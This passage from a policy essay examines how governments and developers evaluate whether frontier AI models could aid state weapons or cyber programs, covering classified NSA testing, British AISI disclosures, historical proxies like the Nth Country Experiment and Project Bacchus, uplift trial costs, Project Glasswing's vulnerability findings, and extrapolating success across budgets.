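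Agencies can also lose access to a model. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by disabling both models for all customers. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One, before the administration lifted the restrictions.

### The arguments over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A detailed public test of offensive cyber skills could help attackers evaluate and improve their own models, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out. A report on flaws in a classified network would help an attacker even more, at least until someone fixed them.

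Secrecy also protects the test. If developers train on the questions, or on copies circulating online, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Max Fenkell of Scale AI gave this reason for keeping the DualChem data away from models in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale still published overall results, which included an average accuracy of roughly 50% across about 30 models and a top score of about 67%.

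Outsiders who see only whether a model passed cannot tell how likely the test was to find a dangerous ability, so they don't know how much a pass should reassure them. An agency could publish the number of testers, their working hours, the number of attempts and the computing power they used without describing the tasks. Those figures would let readers estimate how thorough the test was and give an attacker little help.

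In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the order gives the NSA's director authority over both the standard and the decision on which models meet it, with no outside validation to catch mistakes. The director does not set the standard alone, because the Treasury and CISA share formal responsibility for developing the benchmark. But only the director decides which models qualify, and people outside the government cannot check the decision.

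Liu proposes that government-contracted research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models before cleared agencies make the final decision. The centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. This step would add time and cost, but it would give the NSA a second opinion from people who can see the secret material. The centers would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

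The NSA also wants to use the models it judges. A presidential memorandum from 5 June tells the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency in a hurry to use a model might be reluctant to reach a verdict that delays it. It might also prefer a broad definition of "covered," because developers would then offer it more models early. Both motives are reasons to want an outside check, though neither proves bias.

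The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary program could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. Developers can also leave when participation becomes inconvenient. A mandatory test would solve some of these problems, but companies might then share only what the law required and withhold the internal documents and unprotected models that some have supplied voluntarily.

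Even voluntary programs can put pressure on developers. Campus Technology lists federal contracts, research funding and export controls among the ways the government can persuade them, though the White House has not confirmed any such conditions. The June order that led Anthropic to disable its models came ten days after the president signed an executive order ruling out compulsory approval. A developer could reasonably conclude that refusing a test carries some risk.

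In August five Democratic senators, including Warner, asked the administration to explain how it would classify models as security risks, whether independent experts would take part, and how developers could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer, with a secret annex if necessary. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the framework under freedom of information law, and the government responded with 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

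### Britain's arrangement

British testers publish far more than American ones. For its simulated attacks with Mythos Preview, AISI disclosed the number of attempts, the token limit and that there were no defenders, so readers can judge how certain the results are and whether they apply to a defended network. The American test of Mythos used real systems, which makes it more relevant to a state attack, but the public doesn't know the number of attempts or what counted as a success.

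Britain also connects its public testers with its intelligence agencies. According to Katz, the NSA's British counterparts say they have access to Mythos through AISI. The institute can therefore publish its own tests while the intelligence agencies use the same model without making their findings public. AISI's American counterpart has an annual budget about one-eighth as large, according to the Associated Press.

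The published British results come from simulated networks that contain no secrets, so AISI has had an easier decision about what to publish than the NSA. If AISI tested a model on a real government network, it too would have to withhold the flaws until they were fixed. It could still publish the number of attempts, the computing used and the success rate, as it does now.

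## Stand-ins for a state program

Even a government's testers cannot spend years on one goal or work from a rival's private records. They can run a proxy test, which substitutes a safer or cheaper task, team or material for the real one. Anthropic's crop exercise was a proxy because participants planned how to protect a crop instead of how to cause harm.

A proxy is informative only if it shares the difficult step with the real task. Suppose a project has nine ordinary steps, which a team gets right 95% of the time each, and one difficult step, which it gets right 10% of the time. Model A raises the success rate on each ordinary step to 99%. Model B doesn't help with the ordinary steps but raises the success rate on the difficult step to 50%.

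| | Chance of completing the nine ordinary steps | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Team without a model | 63% | 6% |
| Team with Model A | 91% | 9% |
| Team with Model B | 63% | 32% |

A proxy made up of the nine ordinary steps would make Model A look useful and Model B worthless, although B is the one that matters. Which step is difficult also depends on the actor. A novice may get stuck on basic laboratory skills, while a state's staff may get stuck only on something specialized, so a good proxy for novices can be a poor one for states.

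Results on the proxy also have to predict results on the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring how similar tasks are to each other, and relying on a proxy for less similar tasks only after it has predicted results on closely related ones. Their example of a passing mark is an R² above 0.25 on tasks not used to fit the prediction, where R² is the share of the variation in results that the prediction accounts for. That is a low mark, because at 0.25 the typical error is only about 13% smaller than from guessing the average every time.

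Computer tasks may not meet this requirement when they stand in for laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that novices made a fourfold gain in accuracy on computer-based biosecurity tasks, but that results from laboratories were mixed. The review suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

### The Nth Country Experiment

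In the 1960s, the United States used a small team as a stand-in for a foreign weapons program. American analysts worried that an "Nth country" would be next to build a nuclear weapon, and the Livermore weapons laboratory in California wanted to know how far such a country could get without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has released what the government will disclose about the experiment.

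Livermore's experiment began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had recently finished their PhDs and had never worked on weapons. A third joined in March 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that no expert could give them a hint through a facial expression. All three needed security clearances because American law would automatically classify anything they designed.

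The laboratory expected the work to take a year. The team had its first complete design at the end of 1965, finished a draft of its final report in December 1966 and submitted the design to a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The whole effort took about three person-years. The declassified papers do not give its cost.

Livermore judged the experiment a success. One of the physicists said that James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the report, told them their weapon "would have made a pretty impressive bang." The experiment had an unusual advantage as a stand-in because its judges designed real weapons.

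If Livermore had stopped after the planned year, it would have had no complete design and might have concluded that the task was beyond a small team. Tests with a fixed time limit could mislead evaluators in the same way.

The experiment tested only design on paper. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had the factories, laboratories and nuclear material it needed. The report estimated that a typical plant for producing the material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and would have several hundred staff. One year of running the plant would therefore take roughly a hundred times as much labor as the whole design effort. The experiment left out access to the material, which the National Security Archive considers the most significant barrier to building a weapon.

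The team was also better than a random one. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. One success by a selected team is strong evidence that the task is possible, but we can infer little from it about how often a typical team would succeed.

The physicists also passed over a simpler design that they could have finished much sooner, because they found a harder one more promising and a more appealing problem. Two critics, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, pointed out that this was a logical choice for scientists, but that a country's leaders might care more about quick results. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, uses the term "mirror-imaging" for analysts' habit of assuming that an opponent would solve a problem the way they would. A test team that chooses tasks it finds scientifically interesting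 risks the same mistake.

### Project Bacchus

Project Bacchus, a secret Pentagon project, included the physical work that the Livermore experiment left out. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a small biological production plant from commercial equipment in a disused recreation hall at the Nevada nuclear test site. The plant ran twice, in November 1999 and August 2000, and made only harmless bacteria, according to AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001). The agency wanted to learn how difficult and expensive such a plant would be to build, and whether it would give off signs that outsiders could detect.

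The agency put the cost at $1.6 million, although *Nevada Test Site*, an account by the defense website GlobalSecurity, gives roughly $1 million. *Secret Nevada lab used off-the-shelf products to create anthrax* (Lowy, 2001) describes the staff as a small group of microbiologists and engineers. The agency would not tell AlterNet how many people took part, but its spokeswoman said that someone without a technical background, like herself, would find the work difficult.

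*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) reports that Pentagon officials thought the project showed how easily a terrorist group or hostile state could build a plant capable of producing deadly germs. That conclusion is reasonable for the equipment and its cost, but the project is much weaker evidence that such a group or state could make a weapon, because the staff did not handle a dangerous organism, stopped before the end of the production process, and released nothing.

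The project's test of secrecy was also incomplete. Lowy reported that such a plant could escape detection by American police and intelligence agencies, but GlobalSecurity notes that the public does not know whether the sensors trained on the building worked. The plant also stood inside a closed government site, so the project did not test the risk that a neighbor or local inspector would come across it, as could happen in an ordinary town.

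Law and diplomacy limit how realistic a physical stand-in can be. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons allows defensive research, but officials disagreed over whether a related CIA project, which built a partial model of a Soviet germ bomb, had broken it. Miller and colleagues report that the Pentagon had not told the White House about its own plant. Tucker warned that other countries could mistake secret defensive work for a weapons program and start their own in response. He wanted the United States to declare such projects and run some of them with allies. A stand-in that is harmless at every stage avoids most of this problem, and researchers can publish it.

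### Long projects by expert teams

To find out how much AI speeds up a state's specialists, testers could give experienced teams a harmless research project about as long and difficult as the state's work, then compare how long teams took with and without the model. The project would need a realistic mix of design, laboratory work and waiting, because faster design alone does little to shorten a long program.

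One reason such trials are rare is probably cost, because finishing times vary a lot between teams. To have an 80% chance of detecting a speedup by a factor s at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln s)²

teams in each group, where σ measures the spread of finishing times on a logarithmic scale. Suppose σ is 0.5, which means that about two-thirds of teams take between 0.6 and 1.65 times as long as the typical team. To detect a doubling of speed, the trial then needs about nine teams in each group. If each team has ten people and a project takes a year, that is up to 180 person-years, or $36 million at an assumed $200,000 per person-year.

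Smaller effects cost far more to detect. A 25% speedup would save a ten-year program two years, but detecting it would require about 79 teams in each group and more than $300 million. A trial that a government could plausibly afford might therefore detect a doubling of speed but miss this improvement.

Testers could cut the cost by giving each team several shorter projects and letting it use the model on half of them, chosen at random. Each team would then serve as its own comparison, which would remove much of the variation. But shorter projects would not show what happens when a team has used a model for a year, learned its weaknesses, and built software around it.

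### Harmless materials

Practical skill is easier to test safely, because many laboratory techniques are the same whether or not the material is dangerous. The 153-person trial in Massachusetts relied on this. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a smaller pilot study, in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a complex procedure common in biological research. One group used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other used only the internet. The pilot was too small to produce a statistically significant result. The researchers also saw value in watching people work with the model, since observers can see where someone gets stuck and a success rate does not record this.

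Both studies used novices, but an established state program would not. A closer stand-in would test whether a model can help one professional team pass a skill to another. One laboratory could develop a harmless but difficult production process and write it up. Other laboratories would try to reproduce it from the documents, half of them with a model, and researchers would time them all. The Soviet institute that tried to reproduce a process from 400 pages of documents needed about five years. If laboratories with a model reproduced a comparably difficult process much faster, that would be good evidence that AI can replace some of the personal contact on which state programs have relied.

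A process that any competent laboratory can reproduce in a week would leave out the difficult step. The stand-in would also miss the delays of handling dangerous material and keeping the work secret, so it might overstate the speed of a real program.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding flaws in important software, is the largest modern stand-in, although Anthropic did not design it as one. It started in April 2026 with about 50 partner organizations, which used Claude Mythos Preview on their own code. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company extended it to about 150 more in June. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Value the Markets, 2026), a secondary source, reports that Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in credits for the model. That would be ten times the budget RAND assigns to an ordinary state operation and a tenth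 of the budget it assigns to a top-priority one. Split evenly among 200 organizations, it would come to $500,000 each.

After the first month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Serious flaws (rated high or critical) that partners found in their own software | More than 10,000 |
| Change in the rate of finding flaws, according to several partners | More than tenfold |
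| Possible flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects, which Anthropic scanned itself | 23,019, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious |
| Sample of those 6,202 that people checked, mostly at independent security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws in that sample | 90.6% |
| Flaws confirmed as serious in that sample | 62.4% |

If the sample is representative, the open-source scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. State cyber agencies also search for unknown flaws, so this stand-in includes a step of the real task that used to be difficult. The tenfold gain is weaker evidence of how much AI helps experts, because the partners reported it themselves and because the first thorough search of old code will find flaws that have accumulated for years.

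Anthropic found that human review had become the bottleneck. By October it had more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software and had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). A state has the staff to check them. If each specialist checked two a day, 100 specialists would get through the remaining 23,000 in about 115 working days. The state would not have to check them all, because an attacker needs only a few useful flaws in the right software.

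The project's critics focus on how few flaws anyone has fixed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's public count on 2 November listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. In two months, the count had grown by almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. It appears to cover the open-source scan but not the flaws that partners fixed in their own software. It also misses some fixes, since VulnCheck found 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic. In any case, slow repair gives attackers more opportunity, so it does not make the search less worrying as a stand-in for a state program.

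The doubts about quality matter more. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still undecided. That is far below the 94.2% accuracy Anthropic claimed by November. The two results are not directly comparable, because the scanner leaves the checking to maintainers and one project can be unusual. Still, an attacker who lets a model search without expert review should expect results closer to curl's than to Anthropic's.

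VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws. That figure is weak evidence about states, because they try to keep such attacks secret and would prefer unpublished flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without releasing the details.

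About 1,650 findings in Anthropic's public ledger were duplicates, nearly a quarter of those Anthropic had not withdrawn. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. If so, a state without Mythos could find many of the same flaws, but a state that stockpiled them in secret would also lose some every few months.

Anthropic's published totals for Glasswing mix projects of different sizes and give no spending figures, so outsiders cannot estimate what a state would gain by spending $100 million on a handful of targets. Glasswing would be a much better guide to heavy spending if Anthropic published the amount spent on each project. Outsiders could then see whether spending a tenth $100,000 on the same software uncovers as much as spending the first.

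### Projecting from small budgets to large ones

A test team that cannot match a state's budget can measure success at several smaller budgets, fit a curve and extend it to the state's budget. Microsoft's policy calls for this kind of extrapolation, but Stelling and colleagues wanted more detail on the resources the policy assumes attackers have. To leave a safety margin, the developer would act before projected success at the state's budget reaches the threshold, rather than waiting for its own tests to reach it.

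Suppose a developer tests a model 100 times at each of three budgets and then wants to know what a state could do with $100,000 per attempt. All the numbers are invented. Let x be the number of tenfold increases over $10, so that x is 0 at $10 and 4 at $100,000. Two plausible curves are

steady growth: p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − x))

early ceiling: p = 0.35 / (1 + e^(2 − 1.45x)).

On the first curve, success keeps rising toward 100%. On the second, it can never pass 35%, as would happen if the model lacked an ability that most of the tasks require.

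| Budget per attempt | Measured success | Steady growth | Early ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| $100 | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| $1,000 | 26% | 27% | 25% |
| $10,000 | Not tested | 50% | 32% |
| $100,000 | Not tested | 73% | 34% |

With 100 attempts at each budget, chance can easily move a result by three or four percentage points, so the measurements cannot distinguish the two curves. At a hundred times the largest tested budget, one curve gives about twice the success rate of the other. If the developer has set its threshold at 50%, the two curves lead to opposite decisions.

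The curves are 18 points apart at $10,000 per attempt, and another 100 attempts at that budget would probably show which is closer. They would cost $1 million, compared with $111,000 for all the tests so far. Studying the failures could also help. If the model makes different mistakes each time, more attempts and longer runs will probably improve its results, but if it always stops at the same step, a ceiling is more likely.

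A developer that cannot tell which curve a model follows can plan for steady growth, the less favorable case. If a weaker model follows a steady-growth curve with the same slope and just reaches 50% at $100,000, it would succeed only about 12% of the time at $1,000, so the developer should act when its own tests reach 12%. To allow for things the tests leave out, it could assume the state has ten times the budget, which would lower the trigger to about 5%. The drawback is that a model on the early-ceiling curve would trigger safeguards at $1,000 even though it could never reach 50%.

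A margin of this kind works best for resources that money can buy in steady amounts, such as computing. The allowance for private records or human sources is a guess, because a test team without them has no data to extrapolate from. One stolen document might help more than a hundredfold increase in budget, or it might not help at all.

### Declaring the actor in advance

Zhang would have developers register both the actor they have in mind and how their elicitation matches it. A developer might declare that it will stand in for a team of ten professionals with three months and $1 million, and then describe the people, tools, training and computing it will use.

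This would make safety claims much clearer. If a developer concluded that a model gives "no significant help", it would be clear that the finding applied to ten professionals with three months, not to a government. The developer would also find it harder to change the standard after seeing the results, or to explain away a bad result by deciding that the testers were more skilled than the actor it feared.

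A declaration can also improve the test. Zhang suggests breaking a task into parts and giving the model hints about what the actor would already know, so that it doesn't fail at a step where the actor wouldn't need its help. For a cyber test, the hint could be a map of the network, and for a biology test, the correct answer to a routine planning question. Testers can imitate part of a state's staff or intelligence support this way, but they can only supply knowledge they have, and they may guess wrong about what a particular state knows.

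Zhang also points out that tests with one session and one participant may understate what an organization can do. A declaration makes this limitation easier to notice but doesn't remove it. Hiring more people for a short test would not make up the difference, because people who need a year to learn something cannot learn it in a month, however many colleagues they have.

Developers might also respond by declaring only actors they can afford to imitate. A company could keep a promise to imitate a novice with a laptop and never test for anyone stronger. Outside assessors or governments could prevent this by choosing some of the actors themselves. When the actor is a state, the developer could publish the share of the declared budget it spent and the curves it used to project results at the full budget. If that share is 1%, readers would know that the verdict depends mostly on the choice of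 curve.
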